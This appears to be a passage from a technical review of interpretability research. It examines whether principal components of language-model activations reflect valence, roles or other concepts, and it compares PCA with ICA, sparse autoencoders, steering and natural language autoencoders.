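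Iyer and colleagues ran the comments through seven chat models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters and tried every number of clusters from 2 to 35. They compared the results using the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. Splitting the comments into two clusters scored highest in all seven models, with mostly positive comments in one cluster and mostly negative comments in the other. When they treated the clusters as a classifier, its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative comments, was between 78% and 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neutral and ambiguous comments separated less clearly into the two clusters.

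A continuous axis from negative to positive would fit these results just as well as two distinct groups of comments, because a single long cloud of points with no gap in the middle can also get its best silhouette score when cut in half.

Nor does it mean that emotion has only one dimension in these models. Iyer and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the 28 labels and measured how evenly the variance among the averages was spread over its components. If component $k$ has a share $p_k$ of that variance, the effective rank is

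$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

The effective number of components equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and $m$ if $m$ components have equal shares. With 28 averages it can be at most 27, and in these models it was roughly 8 to 12. Valence is therefore the clearest division among the comments, but the averages also differ in many other ways. Classifiers trained on the labels confirmed that much of this finer information was present, although the clusters often merged similar emotions such as fear and nervousness.

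All these results come from the prompt that asked for the comment's emotion, which makes the prominence of valence much less surprising. In the smallest Llama model, agreement between four clusters and the four sentiment classes fell from 0.129 with this prompt to 0.056 with the comment alone. This suggests that valence was prominent partly because the model had been asked about emotion. However, the comparison covers only one model and four clusters, and the two-cluster split might weaken less without the prompt.

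The team also used labels to choose the data and the layer. They kept only comments with a single label, which excludes mixed feelings, and analysed each model at the layer where the clusters best matched the 28 labels.

### Scenarios about wellbeing

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) tested whether PC1 predicts which of two situations is more pleasant. The situations came from part of ETHICS, a dataset for testing moral judgement. Paid workers had written short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person in the United States. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and its bristles either feel soft or hurt the person's gums.

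Freire and colleagues turned the scenarios into vectors with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model built for that purpose. PC1 alone identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of pairs. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after training on all the labelled examples. The 73.7% is an accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the variance PC1 explains.

People's judgements of pleasantness entered in several ways:

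- **The pairs.** The 73.7% came from running PCA on the difference between the two scenarios in each pair. Both scenarios involve a toothbrush, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the topic and leaves what makes one more pleasant. Without this step, the best result was 68.4%.
- **The sign.** Freire and colleagues used the labels to decide which end of PC1 was the pleasant one, which is unavoidable and adds very little information.
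- **The choice of setting.** They tried 14 models and several prompts and highlighted the best result. The best prompt for one model was often a poor one for another.
- **The dataset.** The workers wrote the scenarios in order to rank them by pleasantness.

The pairs were not essential. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.9% for the same model with PCA on single scenarios and no added prompt. This makes the result considerably stronger, because without pairs PCA had to find pleasantness among all the other differences between the scenarios.

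The dataset is a more serious problem, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge. They count choosing which texts to include as a form of supervision. Pleasantness was probably one of the biggest differences among these scenarios before any model processed them. PC1 might have had little to do with pleasantness if the texts had been diary entries.

### Roles instead of emotions

Varying something other than emotion can test whether valence always comes first. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) varied roles. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 characters, from "gamer" and "editor" to "oracle" and "hive". Three chat models then answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, so each model gave 1,200 responses per role.

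The team used another model to check whether each response expressed the role, and discarded those that did not. For each role, they averaged the activations over the remaining responses, keeping full and partial role-play separate. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model for PCA. Like the emotion studies, this method groups texts by label, but the labels are roles.

In all three models, PC1 runs from characters such as a bard, a ghost or a trickster to professions such as an evaluator, an analyst or a consultant. The roles fall in nearly the same order along it in each model, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The default assistant lies almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues therefore read PC1 as a measure of how close a character is to the assistant that the model normally plays. That seems right, although the list contained many fantastical beings, and a list of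 only professions might have given a different PC1.

The later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, and the two models' versions have a correlation of 0.89. In Gemma, PC2 seems to run from informal to systematic roles. PC3 differs more, and Lu and colleagues put question marks after the names they gave it.

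They also measured how much of the variance in ordinary use these components cover, which none of the emotion studies above did. In 18,777 responses to real users, the role components covered between 19.4% and 33.6% of the total variance, depending on the model. That is a large share for directions found by having models play roles such as ghost and accountant. A useful comparison would be the share covered by the same number of principal components computed directly from the user responses, which is always at least as large. The rest of the variance presumably reflects the content and grammar of the responses.

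Lu and colleagues found almost the same components in the base version of Gemma, and infer that the axes probably come from the original training text. This is plausible, but the base model processed the same responses that the chat model had written, so part of the agreement could come from the responses rather than from anything the models share.

### Text that nobody selected for emotion

Few studies use text that nobody chose for its emotion or theme. *ICA Lens* (2026) comes closest in its choice of text. It recorded one million activations per layer at random positions in 10,000 documents sampled from The Pile. The study describes this corpus as independent of any later test, which an unlabelled analysis requires. But much of The Pile, such as its computer code and scientific papers, has little to do with human experience.

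*ICA Lens* also used a different method, independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the projections are far from bell-shaped, such as when they are near zero for most tokens and large for a few. It can find interpretable directions in broad text. But it usually begins by whitening the data, which gives every direction the same variance, so it can't be used to determine whether valence or anything else has the most variance.

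Other studies suggest that the leading components can capture quite different properties. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), the top component at the 12th layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model mostly controlled the format of the response. Removing it made the model give its answer directly but hardly changed the content. In *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), Mallavarapu and Gu found that the leading axes can also reflect writing style when a model answers a single prompt many times.

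### The same axes in human ratings of words

Psychologists found an axis much like valence long before language models existed. *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), by Osgood and two colleagues, describes a study in which 100 students rated 20 concepts, including "mother", "boulder", "sin" and "tornado". They rated each concept on 50 scales with opposite adjectives at the ends, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Osgood then applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA, to the 100,000 ratings to find which scales tended to vary together.

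| Factor | Typical scales | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad, beautiful–ugly, kind–cruel | 33.8% |
| Potency | strong–weak, large–small, heavy–light | 7.6% |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–passive | 6.2% |

Three factors accounted for nearly half the variance in ratings of very different things, and good versus bad was by far the largest. Researchers later found similar factors in many countries. According to *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026), these factors correspond to the dimensions psychologists use to describe emotion, with evaluation matching valence, potency matching dominance and activity matching arousal.

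Osgood knew that the choice of scales could decide the result, and warned that "you only can get out what you put in". To avoid choosing the adjectives personally, Osgood read 40 nouns aloud to about 200 students and asked for the first adjective that came to mind. "Good" and "bad" were more than twice as common as any other answer, and nearly half of the 50 most common adjectives expressed approval or disapproval. Using scales from such a list makes a large evaluation factor almost inevitable. For a later analysis, Osgood took the scales from *Roget's Thesaurus* instead.

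But the bias in the list is also a finding, because the students gave their opinions of the nouns without being told to. If people constantly express approval and disapproval, representing the difference should help a model predict their writing.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's factors in the lookup table that supplies a language model's first vector for each token. For each of 28 scales, they averaged the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", to get a direction. They measured where 301 words fell along each direction. These positions correlated with people's ratings of the same words at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

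PCA on the resulting table of 301 words and 28 scales gave three main components, which together explained between 40% and 55% of the variance. If the scales had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have explained about 11%, apart from the effects of chance. The components resemble evaluation, potency and activity, judging by the scales that contribute most to them. But Kozlowski and colleagues ran PCA on the words' positions along scales that people had chosen, not on the full vectors. Their result describes how those scales relate to each other inside the model, and their method could not have found a larger axis that none of the scales measures.

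The three factors may not be the best way to describe this space. *Ousiometrics* (2021) argues that power, danger and structure fit the meanings of words better than valence, arousal and dominance do. As with tied components, two sets of axes can describe much the same space, so researchers can disagree about the axes while agreeing about the data. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly compares the whole three-dimensional space from a model with the one from human ratings, as well as the individual axes. The names of the axes still matter. Danger is a property of a situation, so an axis from danger to safety would suit Peiris's situational account better than one from unpleasant to pleasant.

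### Model, language or choice of text

The table shows where human categories entered each study and what came first.

| Study | Where categories entered | Leading axis or division |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Writing and grouping, by emotion | Valence |
| Radwan | Writing and grouping, by emotion | Valence in text, something like arousal in EEG |
| Reichman and colleagues | Writing, by emotion | Probably valence |
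| Iyer and colleagues | Selection by label, and a prompt about emotion | Positive or negative |
| Freire and colleagues | Texts written to be ranked by pleasantness | Pleasantness, in the best model |
| Lu and colleagues | Writing and grouping, by role | Closeness to the assistant |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Choice of words and scales | Evaluation |

Valence, or something like it, came first only where people had chosen the texts, prompt or scales with emotion or evaluation in mind. When Lu and colleagues varied roles instead, a different axis came first. The choice of text is therefore the best explanation for valence's top rank, and these studies give little reason to expect valence to come first in a broad corpus.

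The valence axis appears with 9 categories and with 171, and in stories by several authors. Arousal is much less reliable, and in the study by van der Ben and colleagues its strength depended on which model had written the stories. The choice of text doesn't explain why valence is so consistent, because a set of emotional stories could just as well vary most in arousal, or in whether the feeling is directed at another person.

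Some of this consistency must come from language. Evaluation dominates human ratings of words, and a similar pattern exists in a model's lookup table, before any context is processed. Sofroniew and colleagues guess that a much simpler program would find the same structure in their stories. Researchers could easily check this by representing each story by its word counts, averaging by emotion and running PCA. If valence came first there too, researchers would learn very little about a large model from finding valence first among its emotion vectors.

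Whether the method works also depends on the model. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the nine-emotion method to 14 language models. The axes from six sizes of Qwen3 had an average correlation of 0.995, compared with 0.585 between different families of models. The method found no valence axis in Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM, which are older and smaller. These models may have learned less about emotion. Massive activations could also have hidden the axis, at least in Pythia.

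Models also use the valence axis, at least when judging sentiment. When Radwan deleted it from Qwen3-8B while the model classified film reviews, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 50.5%, which is no better than guessing. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell by only 5.5 percentage points. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in either model.

The most likely account combines all three explanations: valence is a strong pattern in human language, capable models learn and use it, and researchers' choice of emotional text puts it first. Its rank in a broad corpus is still unknown.

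Researchers could already measure how much of the variance in a model's activations lies along a valence direction. They would need only an existing valence direction and a run of the model over unselected text, with massive activations removed. They would then divide the variance along that direction by the total variance, much as Lu and colleagues did for roles. A share of 0.5% would be about 20 times an equal share among 4,096 directions, but dozens of other directions might still have more.

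## Whether the directions of greatest variance are the model's own units

Even if valence did come first in a broad corpus, it would not follow that valence is one of the model's main concepts. That conclusion needs an argument, which researchers seldom spell out:

1. When a model represents a concept, its activations vary with that concept.
2. The concepts that matter most to the model make its activations vary the most.
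3. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, so the top components are the model's main concepts.

The first step is safe, because a model can't use fear to predict a text if its activations are the same whether or not fear is present. The second step treats the size of a difference as a measure of its importance. The third assumes that every concept has its own component, which is possible only if the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other.

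### Common features outrank rare ones

A feature that moves the activation a distance $a$ in a fraction $p$ of texts adds $a^2p(1-p)$ to the variance. A feature that moves it a distance of 1 in half of the texts adds 0.25. A feature that moves it a distance of 3 in 1% of the texts adds only about 0.09, so PCA ranks it lower despite its larger effect when it appears.

A rare feature adds little variance unless it moves the activation a long way. About one in 930 of the Reddit comments that Iyer and colleagues used has the label "grief". To add as much variance as a feature found in half of the comments, grief would have to move the activation about 15 times as far. But news of a death changes what a model should predict for the rest of a text, even if few texts contain such news.

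Variance can also be high where the content hardly matters, as with the PC1 that massive activations create.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably has many more things to represent. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) credits Elhage and colleagues with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network's interpretable directions are not all at right angles. Small overlaps let a model represent more features than it has dimensions.

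The drawback is interference, because the projection onto one feature's direction also includes a small contribution from every other feature present. This interference is small if few features are present at once. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.016, so 50 other features of equal strength would together change a projection by about $0.016\times\sqrt{50}$, or 11% of one feature's strength.

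PCA cannot recover such an arrangement. Take three features whose directions lie in one plane, 120° apart. Each has strength 1 and appears independently in a fraction $p$ of texts. The variance along a direction at angle $\varphi$ is

$$p(1-p)\left[\cos^2\varphi+\cos^2(\varphi-120^\circ)+\cos^2(\varphi-240^\circ)\right]=\tfrac32\,p(1-p),$$

which is the same for every $\varphi$. All directions tie, and PCA returns an arbitrary pair of axes. If the features are rare, a plot of the same points would show three obvious spikes.

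Overlap between just two features can also make a component misleading. Suppose the directions for grief and illness have a cosine of 0.6, and the two features vary independently, each with a variance of 1. PC1 then lies halfway between them, with a variance of 1.6, and PC2 is at right angles to it, with a variance of 0.4. PC2 has grief at one end and illness at the other, so a reader would take them for opposites, although the model represents them with similar directions.

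Concepts with perpendicular directions can produce the same result if they tend to appear in the same texts. With a correlation of 0.6 between grief and illness, for example, the variances are again 1.6 and 0.4, and the two concepts again have opposite signs on PC2.

### How far down the list the components make sense

An early comparison used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. GPT-4 described what seemed to activate each direction in one MLP layer, and a second model tested the description by using it to predict the direction's activity on other text. Roughly the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but later ones were not noticeably better than single neurons, the layer's individual coordinates. Directions from sparse coding, the technique behind SAEs, scored higher than PCA or neurons.

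This is roughly what we would expect if a few features are each common enough to dominate a component and the rest are mixed together. The number 30 may not carry over to larger models or to the residual stream.

The comparison with neurons had the opposite result for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) generated a row of images for each component and each neuron, running from one end of its range to the other. They showed 22 people the row in its proper order and shuffled, and asked which version changed coherently. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer.

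In one layer, the first 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, while it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. PCA could not have done worse than neurons on this measure, because no set of 42 directions can account for more variance than the first 42 components. Removing the top components also hurt the classifier more than removing the top neurons in most layers, but this is partly because it removed more of the variance. The experiment with people is better evidence, but it shows only that components are easier to interpret than neurons. That is a weak standard, and meeting it doesn't make components the network's own units.

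The same group had earlier tested PCA and ICA on a case with a known answer. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors that differed only in the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether dark came before light. PCA recovered the spacing and the dark–light order but missed the angle, while ICA recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components must be at right angles to each other. Another reason may be that angle is a circular quantity, which no single straight axis fits well. They judged the matches by eye and warn of confirmation bias.

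### Contrast pairs and the reply to them

Researchers can improve PCA's chances by arranging the texts so that the concept they want is the main difference left. Burns and colleagues did this for truth, using contrast pairs. A contrast pair is one question with each of two opposite answers attached, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". In an idealised model, the two activations for question $i$ are

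$$h_i^+=c_i+a+s_i t,\qquad h_i^-=c_i+b-s_i t,$$

where $c_i$ is everything about the question, $a$ and $b$ are the effects of the words "Yes" and "No", $t$ is the direction for truth, and $s_i$ is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 otherwise. Subtracting gives $(a-b)+2s_i t$. The term $a-b$ is the same for all questions, so centring removes it, provided that "Yes" is correct about half the time. Only $\pm2t$ remains, and PC1 must be the truth direction.

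Real activations are less tidy, but the method worked fairly well. As reported earlier, PC1 averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a classifier trained on labels.

Burns and colleagues also proposed a method designed specifically for truth, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It learns to turn the two activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each answer is true, by minimising

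$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term of the CCS loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises assigning 0.5 to each. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. CCS reached 71.2% accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) show in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both conditions. Suppose $h$ is 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. If $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$, the first term is $(h-h)^2=0$, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. The same holds for any other such property. The proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a solution in practice, so they tested whether it does.

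One experiment used film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. On ordinary prompts, PCA, k-means and CCS identified the sentiment well without using labels. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing, for all three methods. PCA and k-means instead detected which word came last, and so did CCS in many of its runs.

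Both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, so in the idealised model the word would be part of $c_i$ and cancel. It didn't cancel, which suggests that the extra word changes how the model represents "positive" and "negative" before it. Subtraction removes only what the two texts have in common, so an effect that depends on both the extra word and the word "positive" or "negative" can remain.

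A more realistic distraction was a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might represent only whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the one used earlier, rather than an opinion.

In both experiments, the first component no longer tracked the real sentiment, but the model still represented it, and it was visible in a plot of the first three components. In a subtler test, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies. PCA still mostly recovered the correct answers, while nearly half of the CCS runs recovered Alice's.

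Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations. This limits an unlabelled study of human experience more than it refutes it, since the aim of such a study is to find prominent differences. But prominence depends on the texts and the wording of the prompt. On a set of difficult factual questions, PCA's accuracy rose noticeably when the model was told to interpret them literally. A broad corpus also has no pairs to subtract, so any difference between its texts could determine the first principal component.

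### Why activations alone are not enough

A direction is one of the model's own units if later layers use it, and the activations alone don't show whether they do. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls such directions features of the model, as distinct from features of the activations.

Its simplest example is a layer that computes $x^2$ from a number $x$. The layer has ten neurons, with activations $a(x)$, and the output is $w\cdot a(x)$ for a fixed vector of weights $w$. Only the position along $w$ affects the output. The activations also vary in other directions as a by-product of the calculation. PCA ranks directions by variance without using $w$, so it will probably not return $w$ as a component.

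Activations also reflect patterns in the text that the model may never use. If people who write about hospitals usually write about waiting too, PCA may combine the two into one component even if every later layer processes them separately.

The post gives an example, directly relevant to emotion, in which a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four directions will learn one for each combination of colour and shape, because then only one direction is active at a time. PCA would find one direction for colour and one for shape, if those directions are at right angles and differ in variance.

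The objects could instead be anger, sadness, joy and calm, which combine high or low arousal with negative or positive valence. An SAE would find four separate emotions, while PCA would find valence and arousal. Psychologists have long argued over which description is right, but here the choice of method would determine the answer. Only the later layers can show which description the model uses.

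In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader objected that the activations alone could reveal that a space splits into two factors. The respondent agreed, but said the model might still not use the split, and conceded that the post is "not a knockdown argument". That seems right, because training somewhat favours activations that vary in useful ways. Variance is therefore evidence of use, though only weak evidence.

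Gradients can supply some of what is missing. The gradient $g$ shows how much the model's output changes with a small change in each entry of the activation. In the $x^2$ example it equals $w$ for every input, so PCA on the gradients would find the right direction immediately. In a full model, one could score each direction $v$ by

$$(\text{variance along }v)\times(\text{average of }(g\cdot v)^2).$$

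This score also doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations, because stretching them along $v$ and shrinking the weights to match raises the variance and lowers the squared gradient by the same factor.

However, a gradient describes only small changes, and it depends on which output is chosen. Using the next token would favour grammar, while using the next paragraph might favour what the text is about. The Apollo post expresses doubt that any public method in its basic form, including those that use gradients, handles all the counterexamples in the post.

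### Sparse autoencoders, independent components and local regions

**Sparse autoencoders** don't require directions to be at right angles to each other and can learn more directions than there are dimensions, so they can represent all three features in the 120° example.

The main fault of sparse autoencoders is that two training runs on the same activations can find different features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if another run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each run had represented the very large first principal component (PC1) with a different set of directions. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features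 that recur to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

Taking out PC1 helps less with ordinary features. Only 44% to 68% of the full set then recur. Earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite found that 30% recurred in Llama-3-8B, although the spaces that the features span together were much more stable. The learned features also depend heavily on the training text, according to the Apollo post.

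**ICA** ignores differences in variance and looks for projections that are far from bell-shaped. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and high when most values are near the average and a few are extreme. For a feature that is either present or absent, it equals

$$\frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)} .$$

The feature found in 1% of texts scores 95, while the one found in half of them scores −2. The score does not depend on a feature's strength, so ICA can easily pick out rare features that PCA ranks low.

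*ICA Lens* tested this on three small language models. Its annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components and labelled 127 of them with high confidence. Small sets of ICA components also predicted properties of texts, such as the subject of a news article, better than small sets of principal components and about as well as SAE features.

But 87 of the components responded mainly to a single word or short phrase, such as "after", and components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context. ICA may therefore be better at finding vocabulary than at finding what an experience was like. The standard ICA procedure also converged in only 2 of 12 layers when run on a million unscaled activations from GPT-2. Scaling each activation to length one and allowing a few unstable components raised this to 10.

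The table shows what three of these methods should return on idealised, noise-free versions of the examples above.

| What the activations contain | PCA | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common weak feature and a rare strong one | The common one first | Both | Both |
| Two independent, rare features with a cosine of 0.6 | A blend and a contrast | Both | Both |
| Three rare features 120° apart in a plane | None | At most one exactly | All three |
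| Two factors in four equally common combinations | Both factors, unless they tie | Both factors | The four combinations |

**Local regions** are an alternative to directions that apply across all activations. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions. Some regions cover a single word, such as "National", and others cover a broad theme, such as films. Several neighbouring regions together cover emotions.

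This could matter a great deal for text about human experience. If a difference exists only within accounts of illness, and those accounts make up 1% of the corpus, it contributes only 1% of its variance within them to the total. PCA on the whole corpus would rank it low, but an analysis of those accounts alone might rank it first.

Shafran and colleagues found the regions easier to interpret than SAE features. On average, 75% of the SAE features active on a text had no clear connection to it. Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered the models better than SAE features did in most tests. However, their method fixes only the space that a region's ten directions span. The directions would fit the data equally well if they were rotated within that space, so naming them one by one requires choosing a rotation. Researchers also have to choose the number of regions, and each region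 becomes narrower as that number increases.

### What PCA still does well

PCA gives the same components every time it is run on the same data, except that the sign of each component is arbitrary and so is the choice of axes among directions with equal variance. It needs no training, and the components' shares of variance add up to 100%, so a researcher always knows how much variance the first ten components leave out. It is also good at exposing problems such as massive activations.

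PCA also loses less of the total variance than any other set of the same number of directions. SAEs do better when they can choose different directions for each token. The SAEs Delisle and Tan trained, with 64 directions active at a time, reproduced the variance outside PC1 better than 64 principal components did, but still missed 12% to 33% of it.

PCA suits properties that nearly every text has to some degree, such as formality or valence, but it is a poor way to look for grief, which most texts lack. It also finds a space more reliably than it finds the axes within it, so it makes sense to keep the first few dozen components and use another method, such as ICA, to look for meaningful directions in the space they span.

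Averaging over passages favours PCA as well. An SAE requires each activation to be a sum of a few directions. That may be true of a single token, but the average over a 250-token passage contains traces of hundreds of features. Averaging also tends to make projections more bell-shaped, which makes it harder for ICA to find directions, because it looks for projections that are not bell-shaped. Researchers who want to use either method on whole texts should apply it to the tokens first and then average the results, as *ICA Lens* does when it classifies news articles.

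## How a direction is given a name and how the name is tested

Every method of finding a direction produces several thousand numbers with no name attached. A name is a hypothesis about what raises or lowers a text's projection onto the direction, such as "cheerful texts are at this end". Researchers have several ways to propose and test names, but proposing a name is much easier than showing that it is wrong.

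### Reading the poles and the middle

The usual first step is to sort the passages by their projection onto the direction and read about twenty at each end. The two ends need separate descriptions because they are not always opposites. For example, one end might contain accounts of illness and the other recipes.

Naming an axis from only its most extreme passages can be misleading. Suppose an axis mostly measures formality, which gives the projections a standard deviation of 1, and that one passage in 1,000 is set in a hospital, which adds 5 to its projection. The hospital setting contributes only $p(1-p)d^2 = 0.001 \times 0.999 \times 5^2 \approx 0.025$ to the variance, or about 2% of the total. But in a corpus of 50,000 passages, the 20 with the highest projections will almost certainly all be set in hospitals. A reader who saw only those 20 would name that end of the axis after hospitals,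 even though formality accounts for about 98% of the variance.

It is therefore better to read passages from across the whole range of scores, for example five from each tenth of the corpus. In *ICA Lens*, annotators looked at middling and near-zero examples whenever the pattern was unclear, and they tested their labels on sentences they wrote themselves. One component in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "after". "The puppy ran after the ball" scored −22.7 on it, and the same sentence with "through" scored 1.5. Such a pair is more informative than another page of extreme examples, because only one word differs.

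A second annotator checked the 127 high-confidence labels using new matched sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. Many labels became narrower in the process. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period". The second annotator had seen the original labels, which may have encouraged agreement.

### The words a direction promotes

A model's last step is to multiply its final activation by a matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score. Researchers can apply the same matrix to a direction $v$:

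$$s = Uv .$$

The direction most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest scores in $s$ and most strongly suppresses those with the lowest. This technique is called the logit lens. For the opposite pole, the ranking is reversed.

The logit lens takes seconds and needs no example texts, but it skips the layers between the one where the direction was found and the output, so it is most reliable near the end of the model. It also returns only single tokens. A direction for whether a danger can be escaped might not promote any particular word, and a list such as "finally", "over" and "relieved" fits several different names.

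### Proposing a name and predicting from it

Reading examples for thousands of directions is impractical for people, so researchers often have one language model write each description and a second model use it to predict the direction's activations, as in the Pythia-70M comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the second model predicts the direction's value at every token. In detection, it picks out the texts that activate the direction. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the direction.

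Researchers designed these tests for individual neurons and SAE features. Most SAE features are zero on most texts, whereas a principal component has some value on every text, so a simpler test suits it better. A rater who knows only the name sees two random, unseen passages and guesses which has the higher projection. If the named trait and the projection both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, a perfect judge of the trait will be right with probability

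$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 67% accuracy on random pairs, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 80%. A name can be right on two pairs in three while accounting for only a quarter of the variance along the axis. The pairs have to be random because many poor names would do well on pairs from opposite ends of the axis.

This is probably the most useful single test, because a wrong name can easily fail it, but it cannot distinguish two traits that usually occur together. It also needs a sensible pass mark. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assessed the automatic descriptions of 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9B. Three experts each judged around 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this method, only 45% to 51% of the features had a good description.

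Kim and colleagues then looked more closely at 233 features. Some responded to texts with no coherent pattern, yet a rule based only on automatic scores classified 58% of these noisy features as well explained. The rule correctly identified 10% of them as noisy, while individual experts identified 67% to 87%. This gap is large, though the reference answers are careful opinions that one author formed with a language model, not established facts.

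### Steering and ablation

The methods so far look for what accompanies a high projection. Steering and ablation change the projection and look at what happens. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and ablation sets the projection to its average:

$$h_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha v,\qquad h_{\text{ablated}}=h-\big(v\cdot(h-\bar h)\big)\,v .$$

If "formality" is the right name for an axis, steering along it should make the text steadily more formal in one direction and less formal in the other, without changing its subject. Random vectors of the same length should not have this effect. It is best to keep the steering strength $\alpha$ within the range of projections that real texts produce, since larger values test the model on activations it would never otherwise have.

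Successful steering shows that the direction influences the output, but several names may still fit the result. If steering makes characters worry, the direction might represent worry itself or something that causes it, such as not knowing what will happen.

If a direction is named correctly, ablating it should harm tasks that depend on the named trait and leave other tasks intact. Deleting Radwan's valence direction from Qwen3-8B ruined the classification of film reviews, which fits the first part of this prediction. General damage is much less informative, since removing a PC1 that massive activations create also causes a lot of general damage. A lack of damage is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that other parts of the model may compensate.

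### Translating activations into English

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate an activation into a few short snippets of English. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, an NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

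1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to the original $h$. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

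which reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Nothing in this objective requires the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the team first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

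Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can be false even when it allows a good reconstruction of the activation. Their example is a description with two parts. The first is that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it "is the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first part alone, in which case the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

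An NLA's descriptions can also be tested by steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description that suggested Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the two outputs. This worked about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. Steering with the difference made Claude choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The descriptions therefore contained information that affects Claude's output, which reconstruction alone could not have shown.

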